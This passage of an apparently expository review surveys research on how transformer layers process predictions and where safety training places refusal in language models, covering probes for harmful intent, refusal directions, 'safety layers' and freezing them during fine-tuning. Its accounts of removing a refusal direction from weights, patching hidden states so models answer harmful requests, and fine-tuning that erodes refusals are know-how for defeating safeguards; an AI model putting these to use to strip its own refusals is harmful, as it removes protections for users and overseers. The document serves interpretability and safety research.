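Deleting a layer removes its update and also changes the next layer's input. Swapping two layers keeps both and changes only their inputs, so it tests whether either layer depends on the other's output. If neither does, the two layers produce the same state in either order.

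Lad and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the altered and intact models, averaged over a million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They also counted how often the two models had the same top prediction. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-1 accuracy. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deletion, which they take as a sign that some of the operations give the same result in either order.

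That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions of every model. The predictions spread over many words rather than concentrating on a single wrong one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2's predictions stayed mostly the same.

The tolerance of the middle layers is consistent with iterative refinement, but it could have other explanations. MLP outputs are largest in the final layers, so deleting a middle layer may do little harm partly because its update is small. Later layers can also compensate for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair. A layer may therefore contribute much to the intact network even though removing it changes little.

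An average over ordinary text can also hide the cases that matter most for alignment. At 95 percent agreement, one top prediction in twenty still differs. If a differing prediction is the first word of a reply, it could turn a refusal into an answer. The results therefore do not show that behaviours such as refusal are equally robust.

### Four proposed stages

The ends of the network were much more sensitive than the middle, so Lad and colleagues used CKA to compare layers within a single model. Neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar hidden states. From this and other evidence, they proposed four stages of computation.

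| Stage | Approximate relative depth | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first few layers | combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | up to about 0.5 | build features of meaning from the context |
| Prediction ensembling | about 0.5 to 0.9 | turn features into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | about 0.9 to 1 | suppress unlikely candidates and settle the probabilities |

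**Detokenization.** A tokenizer often cuts words into pieces with no meaning of their own, such as "Liber" and "tarian", which the model has to rejoin. Attention in the early layers went mostly to nearby tokens and became less local with depth. Lad and colleagues compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens formed one long word, such as "refurbishments", with inputs whose last four tokens did not. In Pythia 2.8B, a head in layer 2 moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to its last piece, but did not show this pattern on the other inputs.

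In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the same process in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text. They split the first layer's attention scores into six terms, which depend on the tokens, their positions or both. The position terms favour nearby tokens. The token term favours pieces that belong together. For the current token "iens", one head gave its highest score to "sap", as in "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". This head's scores separated real two-token combinations from others with an average AUROC of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Several other heads were at or below chance.

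This result supports the first stage but conflicts with one detail of it. Lad and colleagues say the first layer matters because it extends the embedding and depends only on the current token, but in GPT-2, at least, the first layer already seems to combine tokens. Deleting it may also be so damaging because all later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

The main new evidence for a **feature engineering** stage comes from probes that predict whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Even the best results were only a little above 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Stronger evidence probably comes from earlier studies that found facts in middle-layer MLPs and decoded sentiment and truth from middle layers.

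Over the same layers, the logit lens gave high-entropy distributions, which spread probability over many words. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model has built features of meaning by then but has not yet turned them into a prediction.

**Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle of the network, entropy fell steadily, and so did the KL divergence between the lens readout and the final output. Around the same depth, "prediction neurons" began to appear, which strongly raise the scores of a few words and hardly affect the rest. The researchers found them by multiplying each MLP neuron's output weights by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every word's score. These neurons were most common at a relative depth of about 0.85, and the KL divergence fell fastest where their number rose.

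Lad and colleagues tested whether such neurons work together by training probes on 32 neurons of GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but the model may not combine it the way the probes do.

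**Residual sharpening.** In roughly the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons became rarer and "suppression neurons", which strongly lower the scores of a few words, became predominant. The researchers also ran five consecutive layers twice each (e.g. 5-5-6-6-7-7). Repeating layers from the second half of the network made the final distribution narrower than in the unaltered model. Repeating layers at a relative depth of 0.8 to 0.9 also improved benchmark scores.

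Joshi et al. (2025) found a related effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the upper layers of several open models, confidence kept changing after the model had settled on an answer. Shifting hidden states along a particular direction brought confidence closer to accuracy without making the answers worse. So the last layers may do more than narrow the distribution, since good calibration sometimes requires lower confidence.

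### How secure the boundaries are

Much of the evidence for a change at the midpoint depends on the logit lens. As the previous section showed, this lens can misread intermediate states in models other than GPT-2, so high entropy at intermediate layers may mean only that the prediction is in a form the unembedding cannot decode. The search for prediction neurons has the same weakness because it also applies the unembedding to vectors from intermediate layers. It would miss a neuron that promotes a word indirectly, through a later layer.

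One of the swapping experiments avoids this problem. Lad and colleagues compared each MLP's output to the residual stream before and after its layer swapped places with a neighbour in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the second-stage layers, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own original output. In the second half of the network, MLPs largely kept their own output, which was nearly orthogonal to their neighbours' outputs. This suggests overlapping, iterative work before the midpoint and more specialised work after it, so both views of the network could be right at different depths.

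The researchers present the stages as a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The abstract of the 2025 conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, replaces the preprint's term "framework" with "hypothesis" and renames the fourth stage "residual calibration".

Lys and colleagues located the switch from current to next token near layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B, but tokens within one sentence can differ widely. At the word "into", the nearest vocabulary entry was no longer "into" by layer 7, while at "musical" it was still "musical" at layer 20. They found no sharp boundary at any layer, and the switch came at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

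### Trajectories in different model families

*Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) compared the entropy of lens readouts across the layers of Llama and Qwen models. In both families, entropy started high and ended near zero, but it fell gradually in the Qwen models and only in the last three layers of the Llama models. In a 32-layer network, those three layers lie beyond a relative depth of 0.9, in the final stage of the four-stage scheme.

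Tan and colleagues also measured how each MLP changed the entropy between its input and its output. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, MLPs raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, left it almost unchanged in layers 7 to 26 and lowered it in layers 27 to 36. In Llama, MLPs raised entropy slightly at nearly every layer until the last. The effect of attention differed even within the Qwen family, raising entropy in the Qwen3 models and lowering it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a model's family is not enough to predict the shape of its trajectory.

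Part of the contrast could come from the measurement. Tan and colleagues' formula for intermediate readouts omits the final normalisation. Without that step, lengthening a hidden state makes the scores more extreme and lowers the entropy, even if its direction stays the same. If their computation also omitted the normalisation, the curves would partly show how the length of the residual stream grows in each family.

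Entropy also doesn't capture movement between equally broad distributions. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, captured this movement by treating the network up to each layer as a separate model and reading it through the logit lens. They calculated each one's log-probabilities for about 10,000 texts from the Pile, then estimated KL divergences from the distances between these sets of log-probabilities. Across 50 language models, those of the same type had similar profiles of divergence between adjacent layers.

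Two 32-layer models illustrate how types differ. In Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 0.61 bits per byte between layers 1 and 2, 1.6 between layers 16 and 17, and 1.3 between layers 31 and 32. In Mistral-7B, the divergences at the same steps were 2.4, 5.7 and 8.6. The Llama readout changed slightly more at the middle step than at the last one. This is consistent with a late fall in entropy, because the top candidates can change many times before the distribution narrows. The middle layers can therefore be active even when convergence is late.

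### Why a layer step and a fine-tuning step are hard to compare

Kishino and colleagues put changes of very different kinds on one scale:

| Comparison | Median KL, bits per byte | Mean | Distributions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent layers of one model | 3.0 | 8.1 | logit lens readouts |
| Two random models | 2.2 | 5.3 | final outputs |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 | final outputs |
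| Before and after rounding weights to 8 bits | 0.44 | 0.80 | final outputs |
| Base and fine-tuned model | 0.40 | 1.5 | final outputs |

The figure for layers compares two lens readouts and so includes the lens's errors, whereas the figure for fine-tuning compares two outputs that the models actually produce. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning changes a model much less than a single layer does. Kishino and colleagues describe the readouts from shallow layers as very noisy and suggest using the tuned lens in future work.

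The scale also exaggerates the contrast, because the KL estimate is a squared distance. The medians of 3.0 and 0.40 differ by a factor of 7.5, but the corresponding distances differ by the square root of that, about 2.7. The medians also come from different collections, one of 50 models and the other of 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, and both distributions have long tails.

Even with a perfect lens, the two numbers would measure different things. The distance between layers 16 and 17 is how far one model's trajectory moves in a single step, while the base-tuned distance is how far apart two models' trajectories end. Two models could both take large steps and stay close together throughout, or diverge widely in the middle layers and converge by the end. A fair comparison would apply the same lens to both models at every layer, on the same text, and compare the gap between them with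 the size of the step at that layer.

A value of 0.40 also does not mean that fine-tuning has little effect on behaviour. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed predictions on this text by a similar amount, but rounding does not turn a base model into an assistant. The texts came from a general collection, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have had little reason to refuse. The researchers also selected any fine-tuned models recorded as derived from a base model, regardless of the kind of training, so the median does not describe alignment training in particular.

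### What the stages predict for alignment training

Lad and colleagues' scheme suggests three ways alignment training could act, although they did not study it themselves. An example is the request "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?", which a base model continues with instructions and a tuned model refuses.

If training changed how the model recognises the request, the difference between the base and tuned models should appear at the words of the request during the feature engineering stage, before the midpoint of the network. A probe for harmful intent should also work better on the tuned model than on the base model.

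If training instead changed the choice of response, both models should represent the burglary equally well. Their paths would separate from about the middle layer, especially at the last token before the answer. There, the tuned model's readout would begin to favour "I" or "Sorry", while the base model's would begin to favour "First".

If alignment training changed only the wording, both models would have the same kind of answer until the last layers, which would then make particular words more or less likely. These late changes could still give the whole reply a different tone.

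The mapping is loose because the four stages describe the prediction of one token, and a request has many. Information about the request reaches the last token before the answer through attention, which at any layer can draw only on what the earlier positions contain by that depth. Recognition at the word "neighbour's" may therefore occur in some of the same layers as the choice of response at the end of the prompt. A depth profile averaged over all positions would blend the two.

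A difference at one depth also does not prove that training altered the stage there. Later layers with unchanged weights can amplify a small early change, as layer 3 did in the toy network. Self-repair can instead hide a change by the time it reaches the output. Trajectories vary between models, so a relative depth of 0.75 may be well inside the narrowing phase in a Qwen model but before it in a Llama model.

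Training can move a stage. Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B to reward the readout at layer 6 instead of the final output. The hidden states at layer 6 became more similar to those of the final layers, so an early layer had taken on some late-stage content. Because the layer 6 readout depends only on the embedding, the first six layers and the unembedding, layers 7 to 36 received no training signal. Yet long training of this kind worsened the full model's predictions. Comparing this model's hidden states with the original's would probably show differences at many depths, including the 30 untrained layers.

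## Llama-2 before and after safety training: where recognition turns into refusal

To refuse a request for help with a burglary, a model has to notice that the request is harmful and then react by declining. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, argued that a model learns to notice harm during pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it to react with a refusal. Their study was one of the first to follow safety training through all the layers of a model. It describes three steps:

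1. In the early layers, the model recognises that the request is harmful.
2. In the middle layers, it associates the harmful request with a negative reaction. Alignment training adds this link.
3. In the late layers, it turns the reaction into the opening words of a refusal.

The main example is Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. Later studies have tested parts of the account on newer models and with better controls. The original evidence comes from hidden states and outputs, so it does not show which weights changed.

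### Probes in base and chat models

Zhou and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. At every layer, they trained two simple probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a flat boundary between the two classes, and a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons.

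The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which are public test sets. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. The researchers sampled 500 prompts and held out 30 percent for testing. They did this for base and chat versions of five model families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The probes were close to guessing at the embedding, before any layer had run. After the first layer, accuracy approached 80 percent, and a few layers later it passed 95 percent. The probes did about as well on base models as on chat models, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that the distinction comes from pretraining.

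They also took the poor result at the embedding as proof that the probes could not overfit. This is a weak check because every prompt in chat format ends with the same template token, so the embedding at that position is identical for all prompts and no probe could separate them. A better check in the same paper used harmless prompts with random labels. Average accuracy stayed near 50 percent in most settings but reached about 67 percent for Mistral and Llama-3 models in chat format. The probes were therefore detecting a real difference between the two sets of prompts, but not necessarily harmfulness.

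### Refusal words in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the model did with this difference, though the lens is often unreliable at intermediate layers. In Llama-2-7b-chat, it produced meaningless fragments at the early layers. Around layers 16 to 24, a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.75, it began to show words that they describe as positive or negative emotions. The last layers refined these into the first words of an answer or a refusal.

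The base model's middle layers gave words related to format, such as "answer" and "quelle", for both harmful and harmless prompts. Other base models gave "List" or "Item".

"Emotion" is a misleading name for these words. The negative list includes "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "unfortunately", while the positive list includes "Sure", "glad", "steps" and "Title". Most are ways to begin a refusal or an answer. According to an appendix to the paper, the term refers only to whether the response accepts or rejects the request. The middle layers may therefore contain a preliminary version of the reply, which would make the second and third steps hard to tell apart.

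Zhou and colleagues measured how similar these drafts are across prompts with a score called Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each of N prompts, take the k words that the lens ranks highest at a layer. Let f(t) be the number of prompts for which word t is among them, and let T be the k words with the highest f. The score is

C = (1/k) · Σ f(t)/N, summed over the words t in T

Suppose there are four harmful prompts and k is 2:

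| Prompt | Top two words |
|---|---|
| 1 | sorry, cannot |
| 2 | sorry, illegal |
| 3 | sorry, cannot |
| 4 | unfortunately, cannot |

"Sorry" and "cannot" each appear for three of the four prompts, so C = ½ · (3/4 + 3/4) = 0.75. If no two prompts shared a word, C would be 0.25. The score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a model that gave "answer" and "quelle" for every prompt would score 1.

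The researchers averaged this score, with k = 5, over eight middle layers in each of seven chat models. They compared each model's average with the share of harmful requests it answered, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Average consistency | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.81 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.66 | 0% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.48 | 7% |
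| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Vicuna-13b-v1.5 | 0.36 | 5% |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 0.25 | 11% |

The row for Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 corrects a misprint. The paper gives this model an average of 0.6822, but its eight layer values lie between 0.39 and 0.53 and average 0.4799. The paper prints 0.4799 in the same row, in the column for harmful requests answered. Another table in the paper lists 0.0725 and 0.6822 as the model's rates of answering plain and disguised harmful requests, so the three numbers are evidently in the wrong columns.

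The paper reports a correlation of −0.516 between consistency and answering plain harmful requests, and −0.810 for disguised ones. With the columns corrected, the seven rows give about −0.46 and −0.80. Using the misprinted row would give −0.06 and −0.86, so the original calculation probably did not use it.

The small number of models is a more serious problem. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the correlation for plain requests is −0.46. Leaving out Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 alone would change it to −0.84. The models are also not independent, since both Vicuna models are fine-tuned versions of Llama-2. Consistent drafts may go with safer behaviour, but these data are not enough to establish it.

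### Harm or writing style

The strongest reason to doubt the probe result comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix. Zhou and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe to distinguish prompts written by GPT-4 from prompts written by Claude. All the prompts were harmless and covered similar topics, yet accuracy averaged 94 to 97 percent across the layers. Claude's prompts were longer, averaging 13.9 tokens to GPT-4's 9.8, but the researchers could not say whether length explained the result. The harmful and harmless prompts in the main experiment also came from different sources, so a probe could have separated them by style instead of harmfulness.

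*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a setup modelled on earlier probing studies, including Zhou and colleagues'. The paper's probes scored above 98 percent on prompts from the datasets used in training. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without using hidden states, mostly scored above 95 percent.

GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on AdvBench and the harmless instruction set Alpaca was 99.5 percent accurate on the original prompts but 20.6 percent accurate on the altered ones, misclassifying about four in five harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to 96 percent. The probe had evidently relied on AdvBench's typical phrasing.

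Base models had the same problem, and so did every depth that Wang and colleagues tried. They trained probes on another harmful dataset and measured how many AdvBench prompts they caught:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

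The first-layer probes had scored 94 to 98 percent on familiar data. High accuracy in the earliest layers is therefore poor evidence that recognition happens there.

These failures do not show that the models cannot recognize harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three tuned models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. A probe can also fail on new data because its threshold is in the wrong place, even if it still scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures only the ranking.

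Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, removed final punctuation from the prompts before testing how well a direction separated harmful from harmless ones. The AdvBench prompts all ended with a full stop and most Alpaca prompts did not, so punctuation alone could separate the two sets almost perfectly. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts then reached an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The test set included three sources not used to fit the direction, one of them a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

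In each of the four model families, the score differed by at most 0.013 among the base model, the tuned model and a version whose refusal mechanism had been removed from the weights. This supports the claim that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But the harmful and harmless prompts still came from different collections, and most of the models had only about a billion parameters.

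*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026) provides the most direct test of when the distinction arises. It tracks harmfulness directions at layer 15 through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. On ordinary test data, AUROC was already very high near random initialisation. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so its score must come from the words and structure of the prompts.

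In Wang and colleagues' altered prompts, harmful and harmless requests share the same structure. On these prompts, AUROC was near chance for the untrained network and broadly rose during pretraining. This rise suggests that a distinction closer to real harmfulness develops before alignment training. A score above 95 percent would not be enough evidence on its own, because it could come from style.

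A probe that is nearly perfect in both models also cannot show whether training strengthened the distinction. Zhou and colleagues plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that places similar high-dimensional points close together in two dimensions. In most chat models, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after 8 or 9 layers, while in the base models they did not separate well at any layer.

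*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found a similar depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by measuring the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and a learned harm direction. The similarity stayed near zero up to about layer 8, rose through the middle layers and reached 0.4 or more near the end. Together, these results suggest that a probe can detect a component that is small in the early layers and only later makes up much of the hidden state. Alignment training may have enlarged this component as well as linking it to refusal.

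### Testing the link from harm to refusal

The logit lens comparison has its own flaw, because the two models received different text. The chat model's prompts used the official chat format, while the base model's prompts ended in a line break. Some of the difference in their readouts could come from the format.

This result also follows partly from the method. The chat model is about to output "sorry" and the base model usually is not, so a lens whose readings gradually approach the output will show "sorry" only in the chat model. As in the toy network, the difference may appear well after the layers whose weights training changed.

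In one intervention that bears on causation, Zhou and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state at the 23rd of 32 layers with an average from five harmless requests. They did this while the model produced the first word of its reply to a harmful request. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 11 to 79 percent in Vicuna-7b, but only from 0 to 1.7 percent in Llama-2-7b-chat. The state at that depth therefore affects the reply in some models, but the replacement changed the entire state, so it does not show that the component readable as "sorry" was responsible.

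*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that recognition and refusal are distinct. The paper compared hidden states in tuned models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. At the template token, hidden states grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that it accepted lay among the harmless ones. A direction taken from the instruction's last token represented harmfulness itself.

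To separate harmfulness from refusal causally, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it makes models refuse ordinary requests.

This supports the general idea of the three-step account but makes its probe evidence harder to interpret. In chat format, Zhou and colleagues read the template token, where their probes may have detected a coming refusal. A base model seldom refuses, so a probe on it must have used something else. So the probes could be equally accurate in the two models for different reasons.

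The direction also depends on the token position it is taken from. Llorente-Saguer found that, within the same layer of tuned models, directions from the request's own tokens and directions from the final template token were 73 degrees apart on average.

Recognition also leads to refusal more readily for some kinds of harm than for others. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, paired prompts that differ mainly in intent, such as one about planning a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis and another about planning one to grow heirloom tomatoes. For each of 11 categories, they averaged the difference between harmful and harmless hidden states and removed the part shared by all categories. They then added the remainder to the hidden states of harmless requests.

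In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hate and harassment direction made the model judge requests harmful 60.6 percentage points more often, but the model refused only 1 percent of them. The illegal activity direction raised harmful judgments by only 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1 percent of requests. The prompt pairs largely remove style as a confound, but Park and colleagues kept only pairs where the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their directions may contain some refusal signal.

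The link may also form earlier than the logit lens suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found the harmfulness and refusal directions most alike near layer 12, a relative depth of about 0.38, and least alike in layers 20 to 28. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the logit lens showed refusal words only from layer 16. A refusal signal could well exist for several layers before the unembedding can turn it into words. However, these are different models, and similar directions do not prove that one signal produces the other.

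In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how alignment training affects the refusal direction. They computed the direction separately in the base, SFT and final instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested all three directions in the instruct model, removing each one when the request was harmful and adding it when the request was harmless.

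| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect and was very different from those of the other two versions. The direction that separates true from false statements was much the same in all three versions and worked equally well when moved between them. Tuning also rotated Llorente-Saguer's harm directions only moderately in three of the four model families, by 17 to 39 degrees, but by 73 degrees in Gemma-3. On the whole, these results support Zhou and colleagues' view that training changes refusal more than recognition. However, Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction, so some of the mismatch could come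 from comparing different depths.

Their results also show that the base model already refused 21 percent of harmful requests, and that adding its own refusal direction raised its refusal rate on harmless ones from 1 to 59 percent. Alignment training therefore seems to have rebuilt and strengthened an existing weak link, at least in this newer Llama model.

The Olmo checkpoints support the same conclusion. Harmfulness directions from late pretraining could steer the final instruct model modestly, while those from any stage after SFT worked much better. The direction changed most between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and that change largely persisted through DPO and into the final model.

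## The middle layers that separate harmful from harmless requests

A probe can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones after only a few layers, even if the difference is a tiny part of the hidden state. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds of prompt become clearly different in the hidden state as a whole over a short run of consecutive layers, which they called safety layers. They argued that alignment training creates these layers.

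### Comparing pairs of prompts

The study covers four tuned models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Google's gemma-2b-it and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. The researchers ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions through each model and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. They then compared the states in three steps:

1. Draw random pairs of harmless prompts and compute the cosine similarity of their hidden states at each layer. The averages form a curve through depth.
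2. Do the same for mixed pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt.
3. Convert the similarities to angles and subtract one average from the other at each layer:

gap(l) = mean angle of mixed pairs − mean angle of harmless pairs

The harmless pairs serve as a baseline because any two questions differ somewhat. A gap of zero means a harmful prompt is no further from a harmless prompt than another harmless prompt is.

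In all four models, the gap stayed near zero for the first few layers, widened quickly over the following layers and then levelled off. Li, Yao and colleagues interpret the layers where it widens as the ones that detect harmful intent. The gap starts near zero partly because it is measured at the last token, whose embedding is the same for every prompt in chat format.

The gap between the curves can also open at a later layer than the one where a probe first separates the prompts. Suppose a harmless prompt has the hidden state (1, 0) and a harmful one has (1, a). A probe can separate the two using the second coordinate, however small a is. Their cosine similarity is 1/√(1 + a²), which is 0.995 (an angle of 6 degrees) when a is 0.1 and 0.71 (45 degrees) when a is 1. The curves therefore separate clearly only when the component that distinguishes harmful prompts is large compared with the rest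 of the state.

The researchers repeated the comparison on the base versions of three of the models (Microsoft had not released one for Phi-3). They did not find safety layers there and concluded that alignment training produces them. Their conclusion is compatible with the evidence that probes work about equally well on base models, since training could have raised a from 0.1 to 1.

It is less clear what the enlarged component represents. At the last token, it could represent the coming refusal, and a base model could then lack the gap even if it detected harm just as well. The component could also reflect style, because the harmful and harmless questions may be written differently, as in many of the probing studies.

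### Finding the edges of the block

The widening gap gives only a rough range of layers. To find where that range begins and ends, Li, Yao and colleagues used over-refusal, the tendency of tuned models to refuse harmless requests, such as "How to kill a Python process?", that contain a dangerous-sounding word. They assembled 731 such prompts and counted how many the model refused.

They then multiplied all the weights in a candidate block by a constant above 1 and counted the refusals again, repeating the count as they extended the block one layer at a time. They assumed that amplifying a layer involved in safety would make the model more cautious and raise the count, while amplifying an unrelated layer would dilute the influence of the safety layers and lower it. If the model refused 300 prompts with layers 6 to 11 amplified, 340 with layers 6 to 12 and 310 with layers 6 to 13, the upper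 edge would be layer 12. They adjusted the lower edge similarly.

Baek, in slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, lists the final ranges:

| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 |

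"Middle" is a loose description of these blocks. In both Llama models, the block starts in the first fifth of the network and ends before the midpoint.

Scaling weights is also an imprecise way to find where these layers begin and end. An MLP in these models multiplies the effects of three matrices, so scaling each by 1.2 multiplies its output by roughly 1.7. Every later layer then receives an unusual input, so a change in the number of refusals could come from how those layers react rather than from what the amplified layer normally does.

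In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, a different team (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tried to replicate both results. With nine other sets of harmful questions, the gap opened and levelled off at about the same layers in all four models.

The team could not reproduce the reported edges of these ranges. The original code for recognising refusals was unavailable, so they used keyword matching and GPT-4, whose classifications closely matched a human's. Neither method reproduced the reported number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2-7b-chat. For Phi-3, the upper edge seemed to be the last layer of the network. Two new sets of 731 harmless prompts also produced different results. Depending on the set, the refusal count peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3. The exact ranges in the table are therefore much less reliable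 than the finding that a gap opens somewhere in this part of the network.

### Freezing the block during later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for a new task, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Li, Yao and colleagues tested whether keeping the safety layers' weights fixed during fine-tuning would prevent this. They tried four kinds of fine-tuning data, including ordinary task data and openly harmful examples. Models with fixed safety layers gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the new task. Baek notes that the study covered few models and did not test strong, diverse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

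When a block is frozen, its inputs still change during fine-tuning because the layers below it continue to train. Refusals largely survived in these tests, which is evidence that they tolerate such changes. However, freezing any block also limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. The benefit is specific to the safety layers only if freezing an equally long block elsewhere protects refusals less.

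Freezing does not always help, either. Li, Su and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wei and colleagues froze individual weights scattered across the network and found that this did not prevent the damage. Fine-tuning may have worked around the frozen weights by changing others in the same layers. Freezing whole layers makes such a workaround harder.

### Safety training confined to one part of the network

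Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, controlled which layers could learn to refuse during training. They worked with models trained for long chains of reasoning. Safety training usually makes such models worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax.

The layer experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model built on the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They applied LoRA at rank 1, its smallest setting, to the MLP up-projection matrix in each of 16 consecutive layers. This leaves about 300,000 trainable parameters in a model of 14 billion.

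| Block | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5–20 | 0.10–0.42 |
| Middle | 17–32 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Late | 25–40 | 0.52–0.83 |

They trained each version for ten epochs and saved it after every epoch. They measured safety by having a separate model judge the answers to 310 harmful questions, and reasoning with tests of mathematics, science and programming. They then compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each version reached.

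Training in the middle block gave the best trade-off. It matched training in all 48 layers on the mathematics and science tests and did slightly worse on the two programming tests. The early and late blocks were noticeably worse. Work on refusal directions also points to the middle layers.

This experiment can locate the effect only roughly because the blocks overlap. The middle block shares layers 17 to 20 with the early block and layers 25 to 32 with the late one. Only layers 21 to 24 belong to it alone, but they are not necessarily the important ones. If one run of consecutive layers were responsible, it would have to lie within layers 17 to 32 and include at least one of layers 21 to 24, because otherwise the early or late block would contain all of it and should have done just as well. The run could be anywhere from one to 16 layers long. The benefit could also rise and fall gradually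 with depth. None of the blocks included layers 1 to 4 or 41 to 48.

The result also matches the Llama safety layers less closely than the word "middle" suggests. At the same relative depth in a 48-layer model, those layers would be about layers 9 to 21. Nearly all of them fall inside the block that Xue and Mirzasoleiman call early, which did worse. The blocks in Gemma and Phi-3 match better.

Part of the reason may be that a trade-off depends on reasoning as well as refusal. An early update might teach refusal equally well but disturb more of the computation that reasoning needs.

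The experiment shows where a small update is enough, which may not be where ordinary safety training acts. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights on refusals, the changes in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, so they spread over dozens of directions. Much of that change was probably unnecessary for refusing, because a rank-1 update in 16 layers achieved comparable safety.

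### Copying safety-trained weights into another model

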